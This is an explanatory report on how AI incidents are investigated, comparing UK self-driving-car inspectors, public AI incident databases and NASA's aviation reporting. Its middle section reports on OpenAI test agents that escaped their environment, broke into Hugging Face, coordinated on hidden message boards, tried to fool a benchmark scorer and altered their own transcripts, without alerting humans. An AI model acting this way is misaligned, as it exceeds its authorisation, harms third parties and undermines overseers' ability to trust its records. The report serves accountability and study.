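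### The UK's inspectors

The United Kingdom's law for investigating self-driving vehicles partly follows aviation's approach. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must appoint inspectors to investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to establish blame or liability. They can also investigate events that could have caused damage but didn't. The *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act cite ICAO's standard as a guide.

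The inspectors have strong powers to get evidence:

- **Data:** they can require anyone to hand over information, including what a vehicle recorded around the time of an incident, and to leave evidence undisturbed.
- **Premises:** they can search a building and operate its computers, normally with a warrant. They may take an item away only if copying or photographing it would not be enough.
- **Witnesses:** they can require police to let them interview a witness first, even one whom the police suspect of a crime.

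Anyone who obstructs them, or knowingly gives them false information, faces up to two years in prison. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold what it must provide. The company must nominate a person to answer for that information, and that person also commits the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. Tesla's mistaken denial that it had the Benavides crash data shows why it helps to make a named person responsible for looking for the data.

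An inspector's report can include facts that make someone look responsible. The *Explanatory Notes* give the example of a report that a driver did not brake until five metres before a collision. The inspector may report this but not give an opinion on who was to blame.

The Act is much more cautious about disclosure. An inspector who passes on information from an investigation without authority commits an offence that also carries up to two years in prison. The same applies to anyone who receives the information from the inspector, other than through publication, and passes it on without authority. Consent from the person who supplied the information is a defence. The protection covers everything an inspector obtains, including machine logs, whereas Annex 13 leaves flight data unprotected and the US rule on recordings covers only voice and video.

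The secrecy applies to the inspector but not to the company that supplied the logs. The company can publish the parts of the data that suit it, as Tesla did after the Mountain View crash, and the inspector can neither stop it nor respond. The NTSB can at least remove a company from its investigation for doing this.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires inspectors to report their findings to the government and lets them publish information about investigations, but it does not itself require them to publish a report. It leaves to later regulations whether reports must be published and whether courts may use them. Permission to disclose information that the regulator collects from companies does not normally cover anything likely to harm someone's commercial interests, although the Act allows exceptions.

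Almost all of the Act had yet to come into force in August 2025, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025). The Department for Transport then asked for evidence on how the scheme should work, including incident investigation, in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. In its response, the law firm DAC Beachcroft supported compulsory, standardised data sharing between manufacturers, regulators and insurers to settle claims and learn from incidents. That would get the logs to more of the people who need them, but the public would still depend on the regulations to require inspectors to publish their findings.

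## What was released after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies held nearly all the evidence and largely decided what the public would see. By contrast, UK inspectors will be able to demand the logs after a self-driving car crashes.

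### The victim's notice and OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face published first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week by an autonomous AI agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which it described but did not publish. It listed its findings so far, including unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It said it did not yet know whether the attack had affected customers' data or which model was behind it.

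*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its own role in the intrusion. OpenAI read about the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used them.

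OpenAI (2026) admitted its role in a post on 21 July. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and mentioned a more capable model that it had not released. The post included a chart of how well recent models perform at hacking and an invitation for defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's models, but no logs, transcripts or dates for the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*.

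OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face's notice. There had been earlier warnings too, which OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it was not supposed to have.
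- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed the tests two days later.

OpenAI may not have put all this together by 21 July. But the day before it published the post, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents were using to exchange messages, and the post did not mention that the agents had communicated. As with Tesla's posts about the Mountain View crash, the main problem was what the company left out. The public learned about the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference.

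### Pressure for detail, and Hugging Face's own report

Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for more information, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions the day before because the company was still investigating. OpenAI now promised a technical report "for everyone", but gave no date. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

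Hugging Face released a detailed account on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post the next day. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's report ran to 23 pages and included lines of code and evidence from the company's own systems. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them from 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

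Hugging Face could document what the agents did on its servers but had little information about what had happened inside OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised the detail in Hugging Face's account but was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agent had got out. In its update, OpenAI named the software that the models had exploited to reach the internet. It also said they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, but did not name the services.

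The agents had used a customer's unsecured application on Modal, a cloud computing service, as a base for the attack. Hugging Face edited its report to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. Forlini described the edit as quiet.

Other companies used the detailed report. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic was advertising its product, but it could not have matched the rules to the attack using only OpenAI's seven bullet points.

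### Why the models attacked Hugging Face

In its first explanation, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had broken into Hugging Face to take solutions from its database. Hugging Face's log seemed to support this, since the agents had searched for related datasets. But a log of commands doesn't show why an agent took the files it did.

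Outside researchers reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published it on 26 August in METR's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR studies the behaviour and abilities of AI models, and it worked on the report with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the researchers, the agents could work out the flag for any task within four hours, without breaking into anything. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They then spent most of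 their effort on ways to fool the scorer. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and received full marks.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Information about the scorer, or access to it, came up in 97 cases, and solutions or other agents' work came up in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it thinks the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete.

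The agents were already sharing a way to produce the flags two days before the main attack, so most of them had little reason to steal answers. This order of events is stronger evidence than the classification, and it depends less on the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI did not fully adopt the new explanation. Its technical report, published the same day as METR's, still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which was much the same explanation OpenAI gave in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter summary, again called looking up solutions a primary driver, but further down it acknowledged that most agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of the scorer.

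The transcripts also showed that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended, METR found. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Of the 533 agents that were already active on the message board, more than 90 percent joined the attack anyway. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. This evidence corrected press coverage from July, when Forlini wrote that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. She quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation, and they do seem to have been careful about damage.

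The motive affects which remedy would work. Guarding the answers more closely would not have stopped agents that already had them. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more, because OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22 percent that none of its models had ever solved.

### The terms on which outsiders saw the transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the outside investigation. They planned one two-day visit to OpenAI, but they kept finding gaps in the evidence, so OpenAI invited them back twice.

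| Visit | Evidence from OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and the full set of messages late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | A better account of the agents' reasoning, and signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had | A near-complete chronology, and the discovery that agents had altered some transcripts |

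OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers checked a random sample of messages and could not find most of the agents that had written about the attack in these transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated coverage at about 30 percent. It then ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the message board. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

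OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, which the original agreement did not require. But if it had stopped after the first one, the public would not have learned from METR that some of the transcripts were unreliable.

OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards agents built during training in May and their takeover of parts of OpenAI's own network up to 19 July. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Several of these questions bear directly on OpenAI's responsibility. OpenAI answered some of them in its own report, which METR did not see before publication.

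METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The researchers needed AI to get through the material and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR warns that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out.

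OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about how the main model was trained, citing intellectual property. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

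OpenAI also commented on several drafts. METR acknowledges that some of its editing decisions were affected by concern that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. This shows the main weakness of voluntary access: investigators need the company's goodwill to get in next time. The NTSB can investigate a crash even if the manufacturer objected to its last report.

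Neither OpenAI nor METR published a complete transcript. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's 37-page report also left out the researchers' prompt to the agents and contained no code. METR did confirm that the instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. This makes it less likely that the models simply misunderstood an open-ended request, but outsiders still can't read the exact wording.

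### How agent transcripts differ from crash footage

The OpenAI transcripts were much harder to review than Cruise's full recording of its San Francisco crash, which one person could watch, from every camera, in about seven minutes. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the researchers had to estimate it. The researchers' AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check.

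Even if everything were published, most people would therefore still have to rely on an AI model's summary or on whichever excerpts were circulating. But other research groups could repeat METR's analysis with a different model, which would be a good test of whether Sol had distorted the findings.

The transcripts can also be dangerous to publish because they may contain working attack methods, stolen credentials and other people's private data. OpenAI privately reported the software flaws to JFrog, which makes the program its models had exploited, so that JFrog could fix them. Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses used for initial access before its first notice. Publishing the methods any earlier would have helped other attackers.

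That is a good reason to delay some details and remove others, but it doesn't apply to everything OpenAI held back. Many of the redactions in METR's report, including the size of the agents' budgets, protect OpenAI's intellectual property. The budget figures might help outsiders understand why some agents persisted for days, and would be of little use to a hacker. As with Tesla's redacted crash narratives, the public has to take OpenAI's word that the figures are commercially sensitive.

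Safety filters also hindered the analysis. When Hugging Face gave its attack logs to commercial AI models, the filters blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of Sol without the filters. An outside investigator without that help might be unable to analyse the evidence even after obtaining it.

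The biggest difference is that the agents themselves could tamper with the evidence. After a car crash, investigators may suspect that the carmaker deleted a recording, but they don't expect the car to have edited it. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had made the record misreport what happened when it ran a command. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more skilful tampering, which would be harder to detect.

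Agents also tried to erase earlier entries from their transcripts. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, when its evidence ended. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. If they are, OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a comparison of the two for the 96 altered transcripts.

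In their reasoning, the agents nearly always described tampering as a way to fool the automated scorer, not people. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but it doesn't make the altered entries more reliable. Another organisation's log is a useful check. Hugging Face recorded many of the agents' actions on its own servers, so investigators could compare its record with OpenAI's for that part of the incident, although the agents had broken into some of those servers too.

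### Who was in charge of the investigation

No public investigator directed any of the published inquiries. Hugging Face investigated its own systems. OpenAI investigated itself, and the security company CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's invitation. A board-level committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversaw OpenAI's review.

The authorities may have been investigating separately. Hugging Face had told law enforcement agencies about the intrusion by 16 July, and Reuters reported that the company had contacted the FBI. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked. If there was a criminal investigation, investigators might never publish an explanation of how the models behaved.

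Nobody did what the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of the motive and the altered records, and readers have to decide between them without access to the transcripts.

The public also learned of the attack because Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to investigate it. The company had its own logs, AI tools for analysing them and staff who understood what they were seeing. A smaller company might have missed the intrusion or been unable to explain it. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its network, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have found the stolen credentials and linked them to the attack, but Hugging Face's notice had already made it much harder for OpenAI to handle the matter privately.

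### What changed at OpenAI and what other companies' incidents add

OpenAI took its emergency measures in response to the incident and the internal investigation, before anyone had published a detailed report. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked them completely the next day. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training the main model.

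OpenAI described its longer-term plan in its technical report. It is expanding its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and testing, which had received less attention than internal coding work. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also writing rules on when staff must escalate misbehaviour by a model and who may stop a run, which might have led to a different decision on 27 June. OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. METR's terms did not allow it to test this claim.

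OpenAI attributes these changes to its own investigation, and the evidence doesn't show that the outside report caused any of them. METR's objections did lead OpenAI to collect a far more complete set of transcripts, and OpenAI used the outside findings in its own analysis.

In a footnote, METR says that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, and it links to an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. This makes it less likely that the message board was a peculiarity of one experimental model. To find out how common such behaviour is, researchers would need many companies to describe their incidents in enough detail, and in similar enough terms, for comparison.

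## What can public AI incident databases teach, and what do they miss?

Anyone checking whether other companies' agents behave as OpenAI's did has to start with public records of AI failures. Three public databases list thousands of these failures, from robotaxi crashes to deepfake scams. Most entries come from news coverage, so they show what kinds of failure have happened but rarely explain why, and they can't show how often.

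### From news report to incident record

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 to give AI developers a shared record of failures like aviation's. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor reviews it before publication. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. To decide whether the system helped cause the harm, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Editors normally leave out service outages, mistakes confined to testing, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used.

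The database files each article as a "report" and each event as a numbered incident record, which can link to dozens of reports. A later lawsuit or recall goes into the existing record. If the same system causes similar harm in a similar way again, editors may file the new event as a "variant" of the first.

Editors write a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. They also list who developed the system, who used it, who suffered harm and which systems played a part. They do not investigate whether the claims are true, which is why so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

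Some records also have labels from external classification schemes. One sorts incidents by type of harm, another by technical cause, and a third by MIT researchers' risk categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that no scheme covered the whole database. MIT's labels are the easiest to extend because a language model assigns them, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains.

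According to the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, users can search the text and details of every incident or download the whole collection. A carmaker could easily find the incidents involving automated driving, but it could not reliably find every case in which software lost track of a pedestrian, because a text search finds those only if a reporter described the fault.

### The Tempe crash as Incident 4

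The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* describes the Tempe crash in one sentence: an Uber vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian. The record links to 25 press articles published between 2018 and 2022. The first, from Quartz, placed the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, at a crosswalk. Three months later, a local television station correctly reported that the car had hit her mid-block. Editors preserve each source's wording, so readers can trace how the story changed, but someone who opens only the first article will get an important fact wrong.

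An automatic classifier labelled the crash "Lack of capability or robustness" and named the AI as the main cause. The label fairly describes the software, but the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. A researcher who used these labels to find failures of human supervision would miss one of the best-documented examples.

To prevent a repeat, an engineer would need the timeline of the software's decisions, including the lost tracking history and the delayed braking, and ideally the sensor data to replay through another car's software. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports that the NTSB's docket on the crash runs to more than 400 pages. None of the 25 linked sources is an NTSB document. One, from The Register, covers the docket and reports that Uber had not designed the car to detect jaywalkers. An engineer would get a good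 lead from that article, but not the timeline.

An editor could easily fill this gap by adding the NTSB's reports, since the current guide ranks official investigations among the best sources for a record.

Most AI failures have no public investigation for a database to link to. Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases mostly hold general information, which is enough to sort incidents into types but not to find their causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a newer collection that requires each record to include the mechanism of an AI agent's failure. That should make the entries more useful to engineers, but only where someone has disclosed how the agent failed.

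### How the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC differ

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for nearly all the work that AIID editors do. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the next steps:

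1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant.
2. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm.
3. The software classifies the individual articles too, and if they disagree with the event's label, the most common answer wins.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles and adds details such as the country, the type of harm and who was affected.
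5. The software looks for similar entries, and a model decides whether to merge them.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which describes itself as an independent public-interest initiative, relies on people to choose and label its entries. Its scope is broader than the AIID's. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that AIAAIC included a complaint that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' images, which other databases might not count as an incident.

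| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Public submissions and editors' own research | Automatic daily news scan | Public submissions and manual curation |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | Public disruptions, losses or crises with actual or potential harm, plus controversies |
| Size | Records numbered up to 1828, November 2026 | About 19,533 incidents and hazards, December 2026 | 1,478 entries in a study from March 2026 |
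| Automatic classification | Some risk labels | Selection, summaries and labels | Not part of the main process |

The AIID figure is the highest record number on the AI Incident Database front page. It has more than doubled since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted just over 750 incidents. The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which took one news article for each incident in the three databases.

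The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is the largest of the databases partly because it includes things that haven't happened. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse. Another entry combines an attack on Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK. The monitor's software classified that entry as actual harm, and what seems to be the same Canadian attack also has its own entry. Someone who simply counted entries would treat the test as a real break-in and probably count the Canadian attack twice.

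*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns researchers about such composite stories. It reports that the OECD monitor already had 9,218 incidents, excluding hazards, in spring 2026. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) later combined the monitor with the AIID and AIAAIC, removing duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had caused no actual harm. Of the remaining 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC. The OECD monitor added only 6,129, so at least a third of its listed incidents seem to be duplicates, events already in the other databases, or cases without actual harm.

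Better models could reduce these errors. The OECD's documentation describes using GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old. When Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label incidents, its labels closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100. But even a model that labels an article perfectly will repeat any mistakes the reporter made.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

Databases that record different things are hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common. AIAAIC recorded the country and sector, for example, while the AIID recorded who had suffered harm.

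The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes standard criteria for reporting AI incidents. The OECD studied the AIID and the OECD's own incident monitor, AI classification system and product recall database, then cut an initial 88 criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The optional criteria cover the AI model, the system's task and how autonomously it works. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a company that developed or deployed the system can also describe what it did to stop the harm or prevent a repeat.

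The framework would make reports easier to compare, but it doesn't require anyone to file them. The OECD is still developing a way for people to submit incidents to its monitor using the form. Even a fully completed form would give an engineer much less information than a decision log.

### What news coverage misses

The databases depend on what reporters cover and what volunteers and editors notice. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of all AIID incidents. The most common sources were the Guardian, The Verge and the New York Times. In AIAAIC, 47 percent of entries listed only the United States as the country.

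One editor's search can change where AI harm appears to be concentrated. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added 148 records, at least 15 of them about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of fake election videos had prompted a search through older local coverage. Kosovo may have so many records because someone searched there, not because it had more incidents than its neighbours. The search found events that the international press had mostly ignored, and similar searches in other countries would probably find more.

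Databases can also count a long-running story as more than one event. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that the software will probably treat later articles as a separate event. A crash could therefore appear once when it happens and again when investigators publish their findings. AIID editors are supposed to put both sets of reports into one record. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help them by matching new reports with existing incidents.

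Near misses rarely make the news, and the databases' rules exclude some of the most useful ones. The AIID can record a case in which a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. An engineer would want to know about the second case too, because it shows which safeguard worked. The OECD's hazard category mixes real near misses with forecasts and warnings. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI.

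Companies rarely fill these gaps themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

### What the trends can show

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based database with mandatory reports, because companies testing them in California must report every collision to the state's DMV. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, compared those reports with the AIID's records of autonomous-vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

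The AIID had at most four incidents in any month and none in more than half of the months. Companies reported between 1 and 22 collisions to the DMV each month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage didn't raise the correlation much.

The researchers also classified each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each dataset separately. The two classifications matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

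This doesn't mean the AIID missed most of the serious crashes. California's reports include minor collisions that would never make the news, and the AIID also covers Teslas and incidents outside the state. But its monthly counts can't be used as a collision rate.

Like NHTSA's crash reports, the AI Incident Database (AIID) doesn't record miles driven. When researchers added California's mileage figures, AIID incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, but it shows how a raw count could hide an improvement in safety when a fleet is growing.

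Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a lot by reading the reports behind incident counts. From AIID records alone, the researchers identified Waymo's early presence in California and Cruise's arrival and departure. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history. A better test would ask experts to identify changes in a less familiar field, then compare their answers with data they hadn't seen.

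Trends reported from incident databases can sound more certain than the records justify. In 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database (AIID) called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and called the post a study. The AIID had recorded many of these scams, which is good evidence that criminals were using the method in different places, but the records couldn't show what share of fraud involved deepfakes.

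Yearly charts such as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* have the same limitation. Editors also keep adding old incidents, so the totals for past years change. The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous per user.

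Incident records are better evidence that a type of harm exists, and sometimes of when it first attracted attention, than of how common it is. A company planning to release a voice-cloning product can find dozens of scams in them to consider before launch, but it won't learn how common such scams are.

### Who has used the databases, and why companies don't contribute

The AIID's clearest influence has been on standards. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the database helped lay the foundations for the OECD's framework, which led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. The OECD confirms that it studied the AIID. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* reports that researchers have also used the database to assess risks in healthcare, cybersecurity and hiring. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes using its own records as starting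 points for test scenarios.

Product changes that resulted from a database entry are harder to find. McGregor writes that the AIID's work has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, but gives no example of such a change. Engineers may use the database without saying so, but the known changes to Uber's, Tesla's and Waymo's software followed company reviews, official investigations or pressure from regulators.

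In an assessment published in June 2026, McGregor concluded that the project had reached an impasse. Companies and governments were supposed to collect and share incidents, but after eight years this has not happened as McGregor had hoped.

McGregor thinks companies withhold incidents mainly because a detailed account of harm could help someone sue them. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor doesn't identify a company that withheld an incident for this reason, but the worry is understandable after the Benavides verdict against Tesla. Reporting to the AIID is also voluntary and brings no reward, as Agarwal and Nene point out, so a company has little reason to do it even if its lawyers don't object.

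McGregor thinks governments would face political resistance from powerful companies if they collected evidence of harm, because it could increase those companies' liability. Governments have long collected information about security flaws, but most people see that as good for both companies and the public. New laws in the EU and California require some reports to authorities, but only for the most serious cases.

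Some organisations do publish their own failures. In mid-November 2026, four of the five newest reports on the AIID's front page were notices from organisations involved in the incidents. Two were responsible for the activity that went wrong. Toyooka, a city in Japan, reported that a self-driving bus in its trial had hit a stone wall, and Weill Cornell Medicine told patients about unauthorised use of their data in research. The other two were affected by what others had done. Epoch AI reported that another company's AI agents had tried to exploit its website, and a Slovenian medical association reported that one of its members had appeared in a fake advertisement.

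These notices show that fear of liability doesn't stop every organisation from disclosing failures, but they don't provide the shared engineering knowledge that McGregor wanted. The organisations wrote them to inform the public, and Toyooka did not yet know why its bus had crashed. Government collection of incident reports is also more developed for cars than for most other AI systems, as NHTSA's and California's crash reports show.

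McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That could make a company's products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing, and victims might find the evidence harder to get. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, where cooperation is easier, and add other kinds of harm later. A scheme limited to security would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the Tempe crash.

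## Should companies report AI failures in confidence?

Pilots can lose their licence for admitting a mistake, so they have a reason to keep quiet about failures, as do companies that fear lawsuits. For fifty years, US aviation authorities have persuaded pilots to report anyway by keeping their names secret and treating honest errors leniently. Some technology companies now want a similar scheme for AI, but their position is very different from a pilot's.

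### How a pilot reports a mistake to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA decided to collect reports of such incidents. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, it paid NASA to run the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

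The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Anyone who notices a safety problem can file a report by post or online, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. The form has space for a written account and a strip with the reporter's contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, they pass it on with the names still in it. Accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA, and crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA.
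3. If an ordinary report is unclear, an analyst can contact the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes a selection of the reports.

Except in cases of accidents or crimes, NASA never shows the FAA the original reports or tells it who sent them, and the FAA promises not to ask. The FAA receives the alerts and can search the published reports like anyone else. NASA also bars the scheme's analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

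Filing a report also gives a pilot limited immunity. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller, and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that they reported the violation to NASA within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it. The returned strip provides that proof. The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent, it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years.

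In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former UN official, describes using the scheme. A controller had told Accascina to stay out of a block of controlled airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction. Accascina took it as permission to enter and flew through a corner of the airspace. The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could easily make it in more dangerous conditions.

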